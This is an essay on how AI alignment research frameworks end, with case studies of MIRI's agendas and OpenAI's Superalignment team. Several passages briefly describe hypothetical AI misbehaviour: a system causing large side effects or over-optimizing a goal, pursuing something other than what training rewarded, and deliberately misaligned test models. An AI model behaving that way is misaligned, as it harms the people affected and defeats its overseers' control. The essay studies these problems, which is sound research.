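# How AI alignment frameworks end: departures, changes of strategy, absorption and, rarely, refutation

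## What would count as refuting a framework, and the other ways one can end

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals their developers intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who build them. Much of this research rests on frameworks, which are sets of linked claims and concepts about how AI systems form goals or how people could align them. Researchers who accept a framework use it to decide which problems are worth solving, and the list of those problems is called an agenda. Since the early 2010s, several frameworks have attracted supporters and led to a run of essays and a few experiments, after which little new work appeared.

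Work on a theory may stop because researchers tested one of its predictions, found it wrong and gave the theory up. It may also stop because the theory's two main authors took other jobs and nobody else wrote about it. The two cases look much alike to a newcomer five years later, because in both, papers appear for a while and then stop. Only the first gives a reason to think the theory is false. A reader who confuses them may dismiss a correct idea, or spend a year on one that has already failed a test.

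Alignment researchers have complained that the field records little about how frameworks end. In his 2023 introduction to an index of active agendas, Gavin Leech wrote that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed", and that the live agendas had changed completely in his five years in it. The 2025 edition of the index, from Arb Research, organises about 800 links and also tracks work that did not succeed. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, which is usually enough time to find out that a project has stopped, but not why.

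### The frameworks and where they appeared

Three frameworks account for most of the well-documented cases. The oldest is agent foundations, which studies mathematically what agents, beliefs, decisions and goals are. Its practitioners intend this research as groundwork for alignment. It was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Arb Research still listed it as an active agenda in 2025, with the eventual aim of designing systems that remain stable and safe when they reflect on themselves.

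Shard theory dates from 2022, when Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that training by reward leaves a system with many separate influences on its decisions, which they called shards, each active only in certain contexts. Simulator theory dates from the same year. Its founding text, *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a language model as a simulator, a system that continues text. On this view, the model can produce characters, called simulacra, with any goals without having those goals itself.

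Both theories appeared mainly as posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is, according to its welcome page, a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Alignment Forum is for technical research on alignment. It replaced an earlier Agent Foundations Forum and opened under its present name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. An author who posts on a forum has no duty to close a line of research and can stop after losing interest.

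The post *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that "Do I agree with shard theory?" is a confused question, because the theory is a set of related claims that readers should judge one at a time. The same caution applies to other frameworks. Evidence can count against one claim without affecting the others, so a refutation has to concern a central claim.

### Six kinds of ending

Suppose, as an invented example, that three researchers hold a framework called ranking theory. It says that any network trained by reward settles on one fixed ranking of the things it pursues and keeps that ranking in every environment. A network that prefers coins to keys in one maze should then do so in every maze.

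- Refuted: an observation or argument showed a central claim to be false, and the proponents or the field said so. The three researchers find that preferences reverse as mazes grow, rule out other explanations, and publish a paper which concludes that no fixed ranking exists.
- Failed without a diagnosis: results were poor, and nobody established whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame. After three years of trying to read rankings out of large networks, the researchers have only noise, and they stop.
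- Set aside for lack of time: proponents thought the work could not pay off before advanced AI arrives. The researchers still believe in rankings but expect to need fifteen years, and they think they have five.
- Lapsed through departure: the people who carried the work left and nobody took it over. Two of the three join companies, and the third goes back to a doctorate on something else.
- Absorbed: others continued the work as part of their own, often under another name. A company's testing team adopts the maze experiment, calls it a consistency check, and never mentions ranking theory.
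- Resumed: former or new proponents took the framework up again after a stop. Six years on, a student reads the old papers and repeats the experiments on newer networks.

More than one label can fit a single case, since a framework may lapse when its authors leave and another group may later absorb its methods. Refutation differs from the other endings because it shows that a claim is false. When a framework fails and nobody establishes why, the poor results are some evidence against its claims. The other four endings provide little evidence about whether the claims are true.

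### Why a failed test seldom settles the matter

The line between a refutation and an undiagnosed failure would be easy to draw if researchers could test a framework by itself. They cannot. Any prediction about what an experiment will show depends on the framework together with further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. A test of ranking theory might run like this:

1. If ranking theory is true, and training lasted long enough for the ranking to settle, and the network recognises coins and keys as well in large mazes as in small ones, then a network that picks coins over keys in small mazes will also do so in large ones.
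2. A network that picks coins over keys in small mazes picks keys in large ones.
3. Therefore at least one of these is false: ranking theory, the assumption about training, or the assumption about recognition.

Logic goes no further than that. A supporter can accept the result in full and blame the length of training.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of his examples, which concerns the nature of light. The theory that light consists of fast particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem denied that this ruled out the particle hypothesis for good. The prediction also depended on assumptions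 about how water and air act on the particles, and he thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to.

In the middle of the century the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general. He argued that people can hold on to any belief, regardless of the evidence, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. He thought they tend to make the smallest change they can, to the beliefs they consider least central. This sometimes works. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained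 until Einstein's general relativity.

Some sociologists of science have concluded that evidence decides little and that scientists' interests decide the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan replied that this conclusion is much stronger than the claim it rests on. Logic permits many responses to a failed test, but it does not follow that all of them are equally reasonable. The researchers in the example could train the network for ten times as long, or check separately whether it recognises keys in large mazes.

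The more such checks raise confidence in the auxiliary assumptions, the more a failed test counts against the theory. Let H be the probability that researchers give the theory before the test, and A the probability they give to the auxiliary assumptions all being true. Suppose for simplicity that the two are independent and that the prediction fails whenever either is false. After a failure, the probability of the theory is H(1 − A) / (1 − HA). If H is 70 per cent and A is 50 per cent, a failed test lowers confidence in the theory only from 70 to 54 per cent. If earlier checks have raised A to 95 per cent, the same failure lowers it to about 10 per cent.

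Alignment frameworks are mostly in the first position. Their tools for looking inside networks are new. Many of their claims also concern systems more capable than the ones researchers can test, so nearly every experiment needs the extra assumption that its result will carry over to those systems.

One counterexample disproves a theorem, but mathematicians don't always abandon a conjecture that is still under development when they find one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote a dialogue about Euler's claim that in any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals two. One student offers a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and another demands that the teacher surrender. The teacher keeps the proof and uses the hollow cube to examine its steps more closely. The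 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that mathematicians can always protect such a claim by excluding awkward shapes, but each exclusion leaves it with less content, until it applies only to the solids that satisfy the formula. A theorist who defends a general claim about agents by narrowing the definition of "agent" risks emptying the claim in the same way.

### Hard core and protective belt

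Lakatos (1973) later proposed a way to judge such defences. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, he suggested appraising research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Each core has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about the number of planets or the way the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists working in the programme change the belt and keep the core.

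Lakatos thought they were right to do so, at least for a time. Copernicus published his theory that the earth circles the sun in 1543, and it implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift position over the year. Astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838. If they had followed the rule that a failed prediction refutes a theory, they would have abandoned a correct one.

On this view, a programme should be judged by what its repairs lead to. It is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor its rivals did, and if some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would come back in seventy-two years, and it did. In a degenerating programme, the new versions only accommodate known facts, or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose adherents explained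 each unexpected event after it had happened.

Proponents of ranking theory could respond to the maze result in two ways. They might say that rankings settle late in training, and predict that with four times the training the reversal will disappear in every network they build. That is a risky prediction, and the theory would be stronger than before if it came true. Or they might say that each network has a separate ranking for each size of maze, which would fit the data perfectly but leave little of the original idea.

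These standards take time to apply. Lakatos said that "one must treat budding programmes leniently" because they may need decades to produce results. A framework whose supporters leave after two or three years has barely reached a second version, so nobody can tell whether the series was progressing. Researchers who expect advanced AI within a decade also have a reason to stop early that Halley did not have. They may be right to stop, but their decision depends on a forecast of how much time is left.

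According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend each suggested that the difference between successful and unsuccessful research programmes comes largely from the talent, resolve and resources of their advocates. If this is even partly true, a framework whose researchers leave also loses its means of answering anomalies. An anomaly they might have explained in a month stays unanswered, and later readers may take it for the reason the work ended.

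Lakatos said that there is no refutation without a better theory. By that standard, an alignment framework could not count as refuted until a better one had replaced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he thought scientists must always keep a programme until a rival appears, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without a successor. A standard that doesn't require a replacement suits alignment better, because a finding can show that a central claim is false before anyone knows what is true instead.

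### Three questions for each case

Three questions are enough to sort most endings:

1. Did someone responsible for the framework say publicly that the work had stopped?
2. Did they say that its central claim was false, or only that the work was not worth continuing?
3. Did they cite an observation or an argument that bears on the claim?

"Someone responsible" means a founder, a main author or the head of the organisation that did the work. If no such person announced that the work had stopped, the framework has probably lapsed or passed into other people's research, and the evidence has to come from job moves, the dates of the last publications and later work that uses the same ideas. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained that theories in his field also tended to fade away.

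When researchers announce that they are abandoning a framework, their wording needs careful reading. "This approach has failed" may mean that the theory is wrong, or that a team with a sound theory did not get the results it hoped for. "We no longer have enough hope in this" is a statement about prospects. Researchers who blame poor results without saying what caused them are reporting an undiagnosed failure, while those who stop because they expect advanced AI soon are setting the work aside for lack of time.

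The third question rules out cases where an author has only changed their mind. A refutation needs a reason that others can check, such as an experimental result that would have been unlikely if the claim were true, or a proof that what the researchers were looking for cannot exist. An author who writes "I no longer believe this" tells readers something useful but gives no such reason. A lost grant or exhaustion may explain why someone stopped, but neither is evidence about whether the claim is true. The strength of an experimental refutation also depends on how well the researchers had checked their auxiliary assumptions.

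Public statements are imperfect evidence, because people who leave a project have reasons to be polite about it, and some lose faith in an idea without writing that down. The three questions will therefore not detect any refutation that took place in private. This error is tolerable because later researchers cannot learn from a refutation that nobody published.

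## Agendas that lapsed when their lead researchers left: MIRI in 2017 and OpenAI in 2024

When an agenda stops within a few months of its lead researcher leaving, the departure may have ended it. Or the researcher may have left because the work was going badly or the employer had stopped supporting it, in which case the agenda would have been in trouble anyway. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know the order of events, whether the colleagues who stayed took over the work, and whether the people who left continued it elsewhere.

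### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

Until 2016 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, which makes no assumption about when or how advanced AI will be developed. In May of that year MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda for the narrower case in which techniques similar in character to existing machine learning produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as broadly as a person. Jessica Taylor led the new work, which responded to recent progress suggesting that fairly simple methods based on neural networks could be powerful and general. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

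Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight open problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They wanted solutions that would still work in systems far more capable than any that existed, so they considered a method unsatisfactory if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

One of the eight was to find an impact measure, a penalty that discourages a system from causing large side effects. Suppose someone asks an AI system to build a house for a homeless family. It should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, and its designers can forbid that in advance, but they cannot list every harm of this kind. An earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used a general comparison instead:

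1. Choose a few features that summarise the state of the world.
2. Predict those features if the system carries out its plan.
3. Predict them again if it follows a "null" plan, such as doing nothing.
4. Penalise the plan in proportion to the distance between the two predictions.

A family living in its new house also changes the world, so the system could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, such as the family moving in, but noted that this would also exempt some unwanted effects, such as the house collapsing later because of a bad design.

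Another problem, mild optimization, was how to build a system that pursues a goal without trying too hard. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can reach to make sure it has made 1,000. Giving it a threshold for success doesn't reliably help. If it may stop at the first plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of producing enough paperclips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible.

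Taylor had proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which ranks the available actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. Each action is at most a hundred times as likely as it would be if the system picked at random from the whole range, so the expected harm from any hidden side effects is also at most a hundred times as high. This limit is useful only if ordinary actions are very safe and the top 1 per cent are good enough to accomplish the task. Nobody knew how to define a range of actions that met both conditions for a difficult task.

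The agenda's eight items are research problems, which an experiment cannot show to be false. But the agenda rested on two assumptions that could turn out wrong: that advanced AI might resemble existing machine learning, and that researchers could make progress on the problems before such AI arrived.

### Slow progress before the departures

The agenda lost its leader about a year after it began. MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers had joined. It said its priorities had "shifted somewhat" because of these staff changes.

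MIRI gave another reason in its *2017 in review* (2018). It said it had reduced its focus on the agenda during 2017 because it had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, though it still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly. The same review mentions, in a passage about spending, that the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms.

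MIRI's scores for its own progress allow a rough check on which reason came first. Nate Soares, who set the organisation's research strategy, forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each area, and MIRI later graded the results. The scale ran from 1 ("limited" progress) through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). The figures below come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

| Area | 2015: forecast, result | 2016: forecast, result | 2017: forecast |
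|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved statements, and about a world that contains the reasoner) | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting the reasoning of a more capable successor) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance (limiting the harm when a goal is badly specified) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (stating the intended goal correctly) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

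MIRI classed most of the new agenda's work under error tolerance or value specification. In 2016, while LaVictoire and Taylor were still at MIRI, these were the only two areas where progress fell short of the forecast. Soares also recorded his low forecasts for 2017 on 21 March, more than three months before the newsletter. But he based them partly on how many hours researchers would spend on each area, so a score of 1 may mean he already expected fewer people to work on these problems.

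The scores support only crude comparisons, and MIRI assigned them to its own work. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks results without measuring the distance between them. MIRI warned that three "limited" results do not add up to a "modest" one, so the scores can't meaningfully be averaged or used to say that the team achieved a third of what Soares expected. Each score also reflects only the largest result in its area, so ten small advances count no more than one.

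The agenda was also very young. Taylor and her colleagues published their paper at the end of July 2016, so the year's score covers about five months of work after that. In its *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to the investigations still being very preliminary. Its researchers had also spent much of the middle and later part of the year writing up results and proposals, which Soares called one of the organisation's main errors of 2016. Error tolerance had also scored 1 against a forecast of 3 in 2015, before the agenda existed. That fits the view that these problems are hard whoever works on them, but the score for value specification rose by a step in the agenda's first year.

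MIRI's later scores cannot settle the matter, because MIRI reorganised its categories in 2017 and dropped both headings. It moved most of the agenda's problems into a new category, robust delegation, which scored 4 that year against a forecast of 1. But MIRI credited that score mainly to work on how an agent can trust its successors and how a measure fails once a system optimises for it, so the score is weak evidence that impact measures or mild optimization had become easier.

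### Taylor's own explanation

The best evidence about the cause comes from Taylor's 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the initials are from the 2016 paper's title). She wrote that progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. For each problem, the team had a flawed existing method and a vague reason to think a better one was possible. Often the reason was that humans somehow manage to do it.

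She contrasted this with agent foundations, where researchers had begun with a strong intuition that a solution ought to exist and could recognise one when they saw it. They had no such standard for the new problems. For goals about the outside world, rather than about what a system's sensors report, she was not sure that anyone could state the problem mathematically. She had come to think that the main difficulty was philosophical, and that formalising existing ideas would fail because the ideas were confused.

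Taylor also disclosed that, while officially leading the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things since well before she left. In the autumn of 2016 she worked on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. She then spent time on a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and later on questions of strategy. She thought this had been the better use of her time, but admitted that it made the official story somewhat misleading.

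Her departure alone is therefore a poor explanation for why the agenda lapsed. MIRI was hiring in 2017 and raised more than two and a half times as much money as in 2016, so it could have assigned other people to the agenda if it had thought the problems were ready to be worked on. Instead, it worked on agent foundations and new lines of research, many of them confidential. The agenda was already neglected, and the departures probably ended the remaining work on it.

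None of this shows that the agenda's assumptions were false. The agenda was designed for AGI that shares features with existing machine learning, and by the spring of 2017, when MIRI's leaders were cutting it back, they had come to think such AGI more likely. They also judged AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

The other assumption, that the problems were tractable, did become less plausible. One of the problems was getting a system to detect when its training data leave a question open. Taylor called her work on it an apparent dead end, though she was not highly confident of this and still recommended the paper to newcomers. A few months of divided attention cannot show whether the problems were too hard, badly stated or neglected. No one established why the agenda failed, and its leader's departure made it less likely that anyone would.

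### OpenAI's Superalignment team

One of MIRI's eight problems, informed oversight, was how to train a system so that a human can judge its work accurately. Seven years later, in July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a much better funded team that would work on a related problem. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the same period.

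They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human expert, and run it at very large scale to do most of the remaining research. The team intended to develop training methods that do not depend on humans checking every answer, test whether the system was aligned, and train some deliberately misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Critics objected that the plan was circular, because people would need to trust the automated researcher before they could rely on its advice about which systems to trust. Leike answered that a system of roughly human ability should be easier to align than a superhuman one, and that people can often judge research they could not have produced.

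The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), addressed one part of this problem, which is that people supervising a superhuman system will be weaker than the system they are training. Nobody could yet run that experiment directly, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its labels, some of which were wrong. The strong model will repeat those mistakes if it merely imitates the labels, but it may become more accurate than the weak model if it learns the intended task.

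Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, it has closed two thirds of the gap between 60 and 90. In OpenAI's experiments, strong models generally did better than the weak models that supervised them, but simple training on the weak labels closed only part of the gap.

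This result was encouraging for the plan but did not establish that it would work. The experiment assumes that a small model's mistakes resemble a human supervisor's. They may not, because a model trained on a lot of human writing could imitate human errors more easily than a small model's.

Later theoretical work identified conditions under which the effect should appear. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the two models differ by 0.10 on the same measure, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. For classification tasks, the paper finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It recommends choosing a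 weak teacher that is accurate and has well-calibrated confidence, and not training the strong model for so long that it learns the teacher's errors.

### Why the team closed and where its work went

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both announced that they were leaving. Within days OpenAI had dissolved the team, ten months into its four-year programme. The company said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research, and it put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment.

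Sutskever, who had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November and then regretted it, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and did not criticise the research or the company. Leike gave his reasons for leaving in a series of public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership for some time about its core priorities. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder and harder, and he thought that safety had come second to new products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

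Leike complained about resources and priorities. He did not say that an automated alignment researcher was impossible, or that weak supervision had failed to draw out the abilities of stronger models. The timing leaves little doubt that the departures triggered the closure, but by his account he left because of the dispute over resources. If he had stayed, the team might have survived but still lacked the resources to carry out its plan.

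At the end of May Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company. He said he would continue the superalignment mission there, with a new team working on weak-to-strong generalization, automated alignment research and ways for people to oversee systems that are hard to check. Schulman followed him to Anthropic in August and left for another company early in 2025. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. That company has published little about its methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan he took with him. By early 2025 weak-to-strong generalization had its own theoretical literature.

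The cases differ most clearly in whether their leaders kept working on the same problems. Taylor stopped working on her agenda's specific problems while she was still in charge of it, and concluded that researchers needed new ways of thinking before they could choose the right problems to formalise. Leike continued with the same problems at a different employer. MIRI's agenda ended partly because the people who knew it best doubted that they could make progress on it, which is modest evidence about how tractable its problems were in that form. The closure of OpenAI's team is evidence about how the company divided its resources. It does not settle whether an automated researcher can do trustworthy alignment work, and some people kept trying to build one.

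## MIRI's confidential research programme and its closure in 2020

In 2017, as its machine-learning agenda was losing staff, MIRI began a more ambitious programme that it kept almost entirely private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that the programme had "largely failed". Few alignment projects end with such a plain announcement, but Soares's statement did not settle whether the ideas behind the programme were wrong.

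### What MIRI disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from one long post, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). In it, Soares traced the programme to separate ideas from himself, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of it about three years earlier. He named three themes but withheld the technical details.

One theme of the research was the search for new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer measures the error in a network's outputs, works out how each of the network's internal numbers contributes to it, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network performs well, but nobody has designed its internal workings and people struggle to interpret them. Soares thought an AGI built on similar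 principles would be too opaque to align in practice. He compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. A trained system might likewise pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but produced systems people could understand and direct. The method did not have to be as fast or easy to use, and Soares said the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

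Another theme was to identify parts of cognition that could be transparent, so that people could follow the system's reasoning. MIRI wanted to do this without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The remaining theme was to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. The researchers built software to test their intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to abstract mathematical work. Because this work involved building software, MIRI could hire good engineers, whereas it had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

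Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he could not see how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. A success for the programme would have been similar clarity about what it means to aim an optimizer at a goal.

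Such gains are hard to verify, and Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to recognise them mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He mentioned only one specific result, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns when an agent can trust a successor enough to build it. He had come across the solution while working on the new directions, and in May 2019 MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming.

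### Why MIRI kept the work private

When the programme began, MIRI said it was not publishing results because they might bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment research, and because secrecy would spare researchers from weighing that danger for each new result. It expected to keep the work private at least until late 2017 and to reassess its plans that autumn. By November 2018 the policy covered most of MIRI's research, and results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

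Soares explained the danger by comparing a theory of alignable optimization to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error can be. Its discovery did not make ordinary computing faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Soares thought MIRI should spread its theory as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that other people might use it to build more powerful systems if it was more like probability theory. He thought it very difficult to tell in advance which ideas a given insight would lead to.

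He also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported that their brainstorming ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. This evidence is the researchers' impressions of their own work, and MIRI published no comparison of results.

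Soares acknowledged in the post that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and raise money. MIRI would also help outside researchers less, receive less scientific feedback, and have the overhead of keeping secrets. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but still predicted that, on balance, the policy would speed up the research considerably.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

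MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant", but considerably slower than the organisation would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. MIRI had graded its progress on earlier agendas, but its scores for 2018 covered only published results and left out the private work. It registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore had only MIRI's general descriptions of how the private research was going.

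MIRI next reported on the research in December 2019, when it asked donors for a million dollars (MIRI 2019). Soares said that progress that year had been slower than expected but steady, meaning that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For instance, the team might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into clarifying his own frameworks, since he had expected exciting results sooner, but he still thought they would come "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

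A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic and that its leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding other approaches. Some of the programme's staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work, and others had moved to different experiments. In its newsletter, MIRI said it was "scaling back" the research, which is milder than "largely failed" and fits with some people still working on it.

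Lack of money is an unlikely explanation for the closure. MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although these figures cover the whole organisation and the 2020 total includes the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic. According to MIRI (2025), its team and spending both peaked in 2020. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders amid complaints that the company had denied it computing power, whereas MIRI's leaders controlled their own budget and had made this programme their largest focus.

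### What Soares's statement leaves open

Soares wrote that the project had failed in the sense that "neither Eliezer [Yudkowsky] nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep focusing their main efforts there. This was a judgement about the project's prospects by the two people best placed to make it. Soares did not report a theorem ruling out what they were looking for, or an experiment that went against the theory.

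He also wrote that he did not know whether to blame mistakes in the team's execution, the difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Someone who wanted to take up the research would need to know. A better-run project might succeed with the same theory if the team had made avoidable mistakes, while a hard domain might mean that the theory needed many more years of work. Only a flaw in the theory would be a reason to abandon it.

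Slow results are weak evidence for such a flaw because they could easily have occurred even if the theory was sound. An observer might initially have thought the theory as likely to be right as wrong, and put the chance of disappointing results after three years at 95 per cent if it was wrong and 80 per cent if it was right, since the problem is hard and teams make mistakes. Disappointing results should then lower her confidence in the theory only from 50 to about 46 per cent. A larger drop would require some reason to think that a sound theory would have produced better results by then. MIRI's leaders had expected faster results, so their own confidence should perhaps have fallen further, but they did not publish what they had expected or why.

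Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might save the projects by finding and correcting errors in the team's approach. The leaders kept the pessimism about gradient descent that had motivated the programme. They still doubted most other alignment proposals and expected their next attempt not to resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. The programme failed without anyone establishing why, and its leaders also set it aside for lack of time.

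### The deadline argument

Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares argued that the field is working under a deadline. If a project goes slowly enough, its researchers do better to drop it for one with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI systems. Dropping a project can be right even if the theory behind it is true.

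An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a theory has a 60 per cent chance of being sound but needs fifteen more years of work, and there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI is more than fifteen years away. A rival theory has a 20 per cent chance of being sound but needs only five years, and there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI is more than five years away. Assume that sound work always succeeds if it is finished before AGI arrives, and that work finished later is worthless.

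| Choice | Chance of having a sound theory | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the slow theory | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Continue, knowing the slow theory is sound | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Switch to the faster rival | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Spend two years looking for a faster rival, with a 50% chance of finding one | 10% | 60% | 6% |

Switching to the rival more than doubles the chance of success. Even proving the slow theory sound would not be a reason to stay with it, so Soares's conclusion holds on these numbers.

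But MIRI had no faster rival to switch to. Its leaders were still looking for one, as in the last row, where stopping is no better than continuing, and is worse if the slow theory is known to be sound. The case for stopping therefore depends on how likely the search is to find one. Soares and Yudkowsky may have thought their programme's chances were so close to zero that almost any search was preferable, but they gave no figures. The assumption that late work is worthless is also too strict, because MIRI considered carrying ideas from the programme into later plans.

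The date of AGI's arrival, which set the deadline, was just as uncertain. A transcript from September 2021, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, opens with Soares estimating about an 85 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. He added that he might hear of a group about to build it in two years, or in ten or twenty. A fifteen-year programme could finish within twenty years, but even the faster rival would need more than two.

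### How secrecy affected the diagnosis

Taylor's machine-learning agenda had also ended without an explanation of what went wrong, but anyone can read its eight problems and try them again. Nobody outside MIRI can do that for the programme begun in 2017. Outsiders have no statement of the theory to check for errors, and they cannot rerun the experiments to see whether poor execution was to blame.

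Before the programme failed, several donors had already told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other causes. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) listed this as one possible reason why the campaign had raised only $601,120 of its $1 million target. Other possible reasons included lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in American tax law, and MIRI did not know how much each had contributed.

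Secrecy may also have slowed the research. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until it closed that team in 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He was describing his experience of the organisation in general. Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom MIRI hired in 2018, enjoyed working there but found that some of his projects were unsuited to confidential work because he needed much more outside feedback.

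A later MIRI project shows how this can happen. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes a small team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. Soares kept most of his detailed models from the team because he thought they were close to insights about building more capable AI. The members could not easily separate their own ideas from his, which discouraged them from sharing anything. They eventually talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares, and a teammate objected to the tone of his account. The account is not about the 2017 programme, but that programme had similar rules and also relied on abstract signs of progress, so outside criticism would probably have been especially useful to it.

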